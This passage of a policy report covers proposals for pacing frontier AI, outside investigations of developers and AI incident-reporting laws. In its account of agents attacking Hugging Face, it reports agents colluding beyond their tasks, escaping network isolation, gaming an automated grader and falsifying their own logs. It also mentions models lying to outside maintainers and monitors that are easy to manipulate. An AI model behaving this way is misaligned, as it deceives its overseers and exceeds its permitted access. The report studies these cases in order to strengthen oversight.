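Amodei's November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
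- Outside evaluators would work inside the developers, much as bank supervisors do inside banks.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy a model beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent "recursive self-improvement", in which each model helps to build a better one, faster and faster. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. During that time, its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

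A wait delays the next model by less than its own length, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make research *f* times as fast as the old one did, and the wait lasts *w* days, then:

delay to the next model = *w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *f*)

| Wait | New model speeds research up 1.25 times | 2 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 54 days |
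| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 81 days |

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled over several models. A single new model probably adds less, so the first column may be closest to the present. The wait matters most if self-improvement takes off, which is what Amodei wants to guard against, but even then it can delay a model by at most the length of the wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement begins. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days in total, and waiting 90 days would add at most 540. Häggström would rather stop development than slow it down, but Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced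 AI first.

However much the wait delays research, it also gives people time to examine a model before that model contributes to its successor. METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, so 14 days allows for about one evaluation and leaves very little time to act on a bad result.

Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in that time the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 people are moving to safety work. This is a fair example of pacing that benefits oversight, because the company increased its capacity to oversee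 models while it held capability back, and a delay in which everyone kept doing the same work would only postpone the problem.

### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limiting how capable "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people, so that people stay in control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the plan as a series of limits that developers would agree on, with safeguards required before each step up.

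In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed a limit that developers can keep raising as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism has some merit, because such a limit restrains developers only if the conditions for raising it are strict. Applying those conditions requires a way to measure both capability and safeguards.

For capability, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. If the model gives the piece that comes next a probability *p*, then:

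loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A better model, which always gives it one in five, has a perplexity of 5. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Capability growth would then depend directly on progress in oversight.

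Perplexity is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before the later stages of training and use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be. But the figures are comparable only if developers use the same text and count its pieces in the same way. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki himself raised this difficulty and also pointed out that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Some of what people write is unpredictable, which keeps perplexity above some floor, and a small drop near that floor might reflect a large gain in ability.

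### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the next main stage, developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's comparisons of OpenAI's models on an overall capability score that Anthropic uses.

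| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which a developer could surely build. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could pass a perplexity limit that it should fail.

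He also objects that the limit could make AI less safe. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach a model unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also measure three things: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what overseers need to know, but harder to measure. Measurements of the first two are less reliable when a model recognises a test, and Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads relies on Claude's own ratings. A limit based on several imperfect measures might therefore work better than a limit based on any one of them. Larsen and colleagues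 similarly consider perplexity useful as one part of a wider scheme, but weaker than other pacing proposals.

Developers could also limit the computing power they put into capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers disclose how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. Developers would then shift some of that power from making models more capable to other work, such as serving customers or safety research. In the paper's example, the share for capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent disaster.

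This approach needs a definition of capability research that companies cannot easily get around. For instance, a team improving a model's reasoning could describe the work as making the model safer. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else.

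### Antitrust law

Any agreement among competitors to slow development raises an antitrust problem. Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree to limit what they offer, and agreeing to release better models more slowly could look like such a limit, even if the purpose is safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

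Critics see an antitrust waiver as permission to form a cartel, and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes that charge bluntly. Antitrust experts are less hostile to cooperation, but most are also sceptical of exemptions. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts who answered the business group's question about a formal exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

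Antitrust guidance would probably help developers share warnings more than it would help them pace development. US regulators said in 2014 guidance that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Sharing a list of fraudulent accounts or a new way around safeguards reveals little about a company's prices or launch plans. But an agreement on when to release a model affects competition directly, so relying on guidance alone would be riskier for a company.

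Developers can avoid some of the risk by acting separately. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait on its own, and Kaplan says each developer could use the perplexity limits individually. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly said the companies needed no permission from Washington to slow down. That is true of a company acting alone, but it leaves each company facing the prisoner's dilemma. Acting separately also carries some risk until a court decides, because the lawsuit cites separate public statements as evidence of an agreement.

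### Trade secrets, privacy and developers who stay out

Developers give up some secrecy when they share information. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. He judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks, which suggests that one company's disclosure can make the next one easier. Companies would reveal less if an auditor saw all their figures and published only whether each company had stayed within the limit.

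Sharing warnings puts users' privacy at risk as well as companies' secrets. To match accounts, developers may have to exchange names, payment details or parts of conversations, and most people who set off an alarm have done nothing wrong. If five developers all act on one developer's mistaken warning, an innocent customer loses access to all five services. Developers could reduce these risks by sharing only counts at first, and exchanging account details once the total gives them reason to investigate. Each would still need to check the evidence before banning anyone, and a fast attack may not leave enough time for that.

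A pool also misses requests sent to developers outside it. If two of the five developers in the opening example stayed out, the other three would see 240 of the 400 requests. That would still exceed the alarm level, but someone who knew which developers were in the pool could send more of the requests to the two outside it. The Forum's members do not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. When someone runs a downloaded model privately, as Hugging Face did with Z.ai's in July, no developer receives the requests.

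The main worry about outsiders when developers pace their work is that they will catch up. Parekh cites Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if China did not slow down too. Longer delays would need either a wider agreement or a willingness to lose the lead.

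### The charge of regulatory capture

Even if the law allowed an agreement, many people would distrust the companies that wrote it. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes an unenthusiastic response to the proposals outside Anthropic.

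Sacks would rather leave safety to developers, as CBS News reports in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares his distrust but questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down.

How fair the charge is depends on which rule a company proposes. Mandatory testing can protect established companies, because a smaller rival has to pay for similar tests out of much less revenue. Amodei's plan reduces this effect by exempting companies far from the frontier, but the exemption doesn't help a newcomer about to reach it. A limit on capability instead helps rivals, because the leader has to wait at the limit while they catch up. Anthropic has made a real sacrifice by delaying its next model, but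 its voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants the law to impose on everyone.

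## Outside investigators and auditors inside the developers

Someone has to check whether AI developers follow the rules, whoever sets them, and most of the evidence is inside the companies. Outside investigators can bring fresh judgement, but their findings depend on which records they can search. Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 incidents in a year and its own staff find 80. An outsider who receives only those 80 files may explain them better or judge them more harshly, but won't find the other 20. If the outsider can search all the records and finds half of what the staff missed, only ten incidents remain undiscovered.

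### Six days at OpenAI

In late July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

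OpenAI set the dates under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

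For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this left gaps. OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

The larger set changed their understanding of the attack. They had thought a recurring word on the board meant a phase of a joint project. On the third visit, they learned it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

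To test whether the new set was complete, they also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing. An investigator who receives only a company's summary cannot make this check.

### What the agents were doing

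About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it, more than 90 per cent took part, some perhaps only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task.

In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents found a way to produce the right answer to any task within four hours. They then spent most of their effort making such answers look properly earned. One agent became an organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to test an idea for the others.

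In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent also made the log show a false result for one of its actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated grader and only rarely thought about deceiving people. But a false log can also fool a person who reads it, and the best forgeries would be the hardest to find. The investigators looked for subtler forgeries and found none. They would have expected to see some half-successful attempts if agents had managed anything more ambitious.

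### Comparing the two accounts

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Its account and the investigators' both attribute most of the attack to the same unreleased research model and describe agents trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account, but OpenAI had drawn on their work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations would be.

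The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, although it also describes the agents' worries about the grader. Wijk and colleagues found that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and that many were already confident their own task had no solution. The difference matters for prevention because a developer can keep answers away from agents that want them, but that would not stop agents trying to fool a grader.

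The accounts also differ on how many tasks were hopeless. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved were 22 per cent of the total. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be broken in the intended way. If both figures are right, OpenAI's models had given correct answers to at least 70 tasks that had no legitimate solution. The creators' estimate may be too high, but a discrepancy like this gives an auditor good reason to look for earlier cheating.

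OpenAI's account covers much that the outsiders could not examine, including the warnings in May and June, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the main model's training. OpenAI found, for instance, that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one of the training runs behind that model. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. The decision of 27 June to let a suspicious run continue was not among the questions the outside investigators were examining, although it fell within the period they covered.

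OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say that no other important information is missing. They also admit they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

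### Too much for three people to read

Like the developer, the investigators had too much material to read. Three people spending ten seconds on each of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files would need almost ten six-hour working days. The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, the same three people would need around 28 years to read them all at 250 words a minute.

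The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. One overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked samples, but the material was so hard to interpret that they often had to trust the agents.

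The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Another developer's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a rival. Running a downloaded model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem, as it did for Hugging Face, though a weaker model might have made more mistakes.

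### The pilot at four developers

METR had already tried to assess developers without waiting for a known disaster. METR (2025) planned regular assessments of whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its most advanced systems. For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models. Neal & Leroy (2026), METR's law firm, advised on the agreements. METR published the results in May as its first *Frontier Risk Report*.

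METR asked whether four companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", running without permission and pursuing their own goals. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that agents at all four companies could do this on a minimal scale. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found that agents had broad permissions, that some cloud jobs ran outside monitoring, and that monitors were easy to manipulate. He also found that the models were too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage yet.

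The result held at four companies, so it is hard to attribute to careless management at one of them. The warning about opportunities held up well, but the reassurance about ability soon became outdated. OpenAI's agents left their first notes for one another the month the report appeared, and two months later a newer model led the attack on Hugging Face. That attack differed somewhat from the scenario METR had studied, because the agents were still trying to pass a test, but it showed what determined agents could achieve together.

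The pilot also did not uncover an incident that had already happened. Claude's first break-in, in January, was in Anthropic's records throughout February and March, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Assessing what agents could do takes different work from searching for what they have done, so a developer that passes the first kind of review may still need the second.

### What deeper access brought at Anthropic

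METR has examined Anthropic several times, on different terms. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. It had access to some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single internal document, under an agreement that allowed Anthropic to block the review's publication.

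On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the six-person team's conclusions. However, it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

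The table compares three of METR's reviews.

| Review | What METR could see | Company's power over the text | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI, August) | Messages, about 1,300 transcripts, interviews | Redact non-public information | Limited quotations and removed some background |
| Misalignment risks (Anthropic, October) | One internal report | Veto or redact | Did neither |
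| AI's effect on research speed (Anthropic, November) | A private report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Across these three reviews, the reviewers with the least access had nothing removed, and Anthropic made the largest cuts to a review based on extensive private data. One would expect this pattern if deep access mainly reveals trade secrets. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

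Even a heavily redacted review can correct a public statement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain and described an overall gain of more than 2 as plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, which is so close to 2 that "not yet" was more reassuring than "about" would have been. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

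Anthropic found the January incident when it rechecked its records to prepare for METR's review of Claude's break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, says that the company had signed an agreement. METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November addressed other questions.

### Can invited evaluators act as a check?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

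METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in both May and November, which is some defence against the charge that it is too close to the companies it studies. Donations fund METR, and it has a policy on conflicts of interest. But it accepts access and free computing from those companies, and that help is hard to replace. In late 2025, METR said each of its main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026. The six days at OpenAI alone used credits worth 8 per cent of that sum.

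Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, which partly answer the complaint about authority. Anthropic can no longer veto a conclusion, but no law requires the arrangement, and Anthropic can decline to renew it. METR also cannot order a company to stop a run or delay a release. It can tell the public what it finds, which may be enough when the company cares about its reputation and the finding is easy to understand.

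The shortage of people is harder to fix. Rein looked for weaknesses at Anthropic for the pilot, then helped test OpenAI's monitoring in the summer. If each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members took in a team as large as Anthropic's, they would need 36 evaluators, and developers compete for people with the same skills. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. More evaluators would help, but they need more than access to the company. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Outsiders cannot repeat some of the work at OpenAI while they lack access to the main model.

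A small group of evaluators that knows several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes it lost no sensitive information. It treated both events as near misses and spent more on security.

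### From invitations to regular audits

Several proposals would make outside review a routine duty. Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. These range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The investigation at OpenAI would rank near the bottom, because it was short and relied on OpenAI for data. AEF-1, a standard for evaluators, addresses independence. A shared standard would help readers judge whether it is acceptable for an evaluator to take free computing from the company.

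Under another proposal, a government would license private organisations to verify developers' safety. Officials would set the requirements and supervise a handful of verifiers, so the state would need fewer experts of its own, though still enough to recognise a bad audit. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the most lenient one may attract the most business. The government could prevent this by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a common levy.

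Illinois has gone furthest in law with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. Outside review of the developers it covers will no longer depend on their invitation. But the law does not increase the number of qualified auditors, and if METR's trend continues, the length of task that agents can complete will grow nearly sevenfold between one audit and the next. An annual audit could establish whether a company monitors its tests and keeps proper records, but it would come too late to stop a break-in that lasts a weekend.

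Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there is no settled way to measure the risk. She wants outsiders to work more like scientists, who gather new evidence and publish it with their methods. Other developers could then copy what works, and outside experts could judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Her own team did not publish its prompts or code, and METR's November report was heavily redacted, which shows how much a developer's secrets can limit this approach.

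Her objection is strong against audits that certify a model as "safe" but weaker against audits that check specific facts. An auditor does not need a theory of AI risk to test whether a supposedly sealed machine can reach the internet, measure what share of agents' activity the monitors cover, or ask who received an alert and what they did. Those checks could have exposed the open connection in Irregular's tests and the decision to let OpenAI's suspicious run continue.

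## Public authorities: incident reports, inspection powers and international agreements

METR's team can work inside Anthropic only while Anthropic agrees, and Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028. Governments can also learn what developers' agents do by ordering developers to report incidents and answer questions. They can collect reports from rival developers and from victims, who may not realise that they are dealing with the same event. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to this reporting, because a company that tells a regulator about an incident is not making an agreement with its competitors. Intelligence agencies may know more about foreign attackers than any company does.

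How much this would have helped in July 2026 depends on what the reporting laws count as an incident, when the deadline starts, and who gets the report.

### Three reporting laws

California and New York define most of their terms identically. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. Such a company must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

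- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. The laws define this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision.
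- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test intended to provoke such behaviour.

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It also covers serious harm to property or the environment, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

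The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, adds fixed reporting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadline may be shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death because a breach can spread. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta has not signed.

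| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
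| Who may see it next | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | The Code names no one else |
| Duty to warn other companies | None | None | None in the Code's reporting rules |

California and New York give developers 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

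### Would the July events have counted?

The state laws cover internal testing because they define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it is for sale. Developers must state in an incident report whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send officials a summary, every three months by default, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

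The attack on Hugging Face would have fallen outside most of the definition because it did too little harm. Nobody died or was injured, and although Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, the cost was surely far below $1 billion.

The remaining criterion is deception, and a lawyer could reasonably argue either side. OpenAI's agents got around their network isolation, and some falsified their logs. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, not to escape monitoring, and that small forgeries do not show a higher risk of catastrophe. It would have more trouble relying on the exception for tests, because ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI.

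Deceiving anyone other than the developer does not count as a reportable incident. This would exclude the UK institute's test, in which Mythos 5 lied to an open-source project's maintainers. Google says Gemini broke into three companies without causing harm, so neither state's law would clearly have required a report of the break-ins.

The EU's rules are a better fit. The Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and its definition of a model's "use" includes use by the developer itself. But where the Code and the Act differ, the Act takes precedence, and its definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches separately. Having to rebuild a third of a company's infrastructure could well count as serious harm to property, but it would be harder to argue that an intrusion in which an agent looked around and left does.

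### When the deadline would have started

If the July events did qualify and New York's law had already been in force, the deadlines would still depend on when OpenAI knew enough to trigger them. The table compares 27 June, when its staff confirmed that agents were moving through its research network, with 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face.

| Rule | Report due if the deadline ran from 27 June | Report due if it ran from 20 July |
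|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| EU Code, 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines are counted from the later start, they all fall after OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public. If they are counted from the earlier start, New York would have had a report eleven days before agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, and the AI Office would have had one nine days before. California's report could have arrived a day after the extraction.

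On 27 June the known harm was confined to OpenAI's own network, so the June activity was at most a near miss for anyone outside. Under the Code, companies are asked to report patterns of near misses only as part of a fuller report on a serious incident. Regulators would be more likely to catch warnings like the one in June if companies had to report each near miss separately, but they would also have more work. If six developers each reported ten near misses a week, and each report took an official two days to examine, the work would occupy 24 officials full-time.

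A reporting duty also does nothing about incidents the developer has not noticed. For Claude's break-in in January, no deadline would have started until Anthropic found it in August. A company that fears fines has a slight reason not to look. New York's wording helps a little, because a developer that has the relevant facts cannot delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. The Code similarly covers incidents in which a company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, to make reporting less threatening. None of this makes a developer search its old records, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement.

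### Would a report have reached anyone who needed it?

A report filed in time might still not have helped Hugging Face. New York's office may consider the need to coordinate with "other entities" when it decides whether to pass on a report, but the law authorises it to send reports only to government bodies. Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York, which is too late for a company that needs to cancel stolen credentials.

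Europe had the same gap in July. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to a reposted article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If Anthropic told the Commission about the Mythos 5 incident immediately after identifying it, the Commission could have warned the UK institute roughly a day before the same model misbehaved there. The Code's reporting rules did not require the Commission to do so.

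Cybersecurity law offers a different model, in which the victim reports the attack. An attack by an AI system can then be reported even if the system's owner notices nothing. The UK government's *Incident reporting* describes a bill that would require regulated organisations to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of learning of an attack, and to file a fuller report within 72 hours. One purpose is to help other organisations strengthen their defences.

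If such a rule had covered Hugging Face, the authorities would have known by 14 July, the day after the company shut the agents out. That deadline fell two days before the company's public notice and five days before the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. Officials could have asked every large developer to search its records for the outside account the agents had used. Hugging Face could have asked the developers itself, but a regulator is more likely to get a prompt answer from all of them.

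New York's law will put some of this in place. Every large developer must name three contacts for official inquiries, and members of the public can report incidents, as they can in California. A victim could therefore report an attack without knowing whose agent was responsible. The state offices that receive these reports must review those from developers but are not required to review those from the public, so an understaffed office could leave the victim's part of the evidence unread.

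### The European Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control and cyber offence, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

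The power to demand information may matter more to oversight than the fines. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". Before August, the EU had to rely on persuasion, and it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

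The Commission first used the new powers on the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

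Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU.

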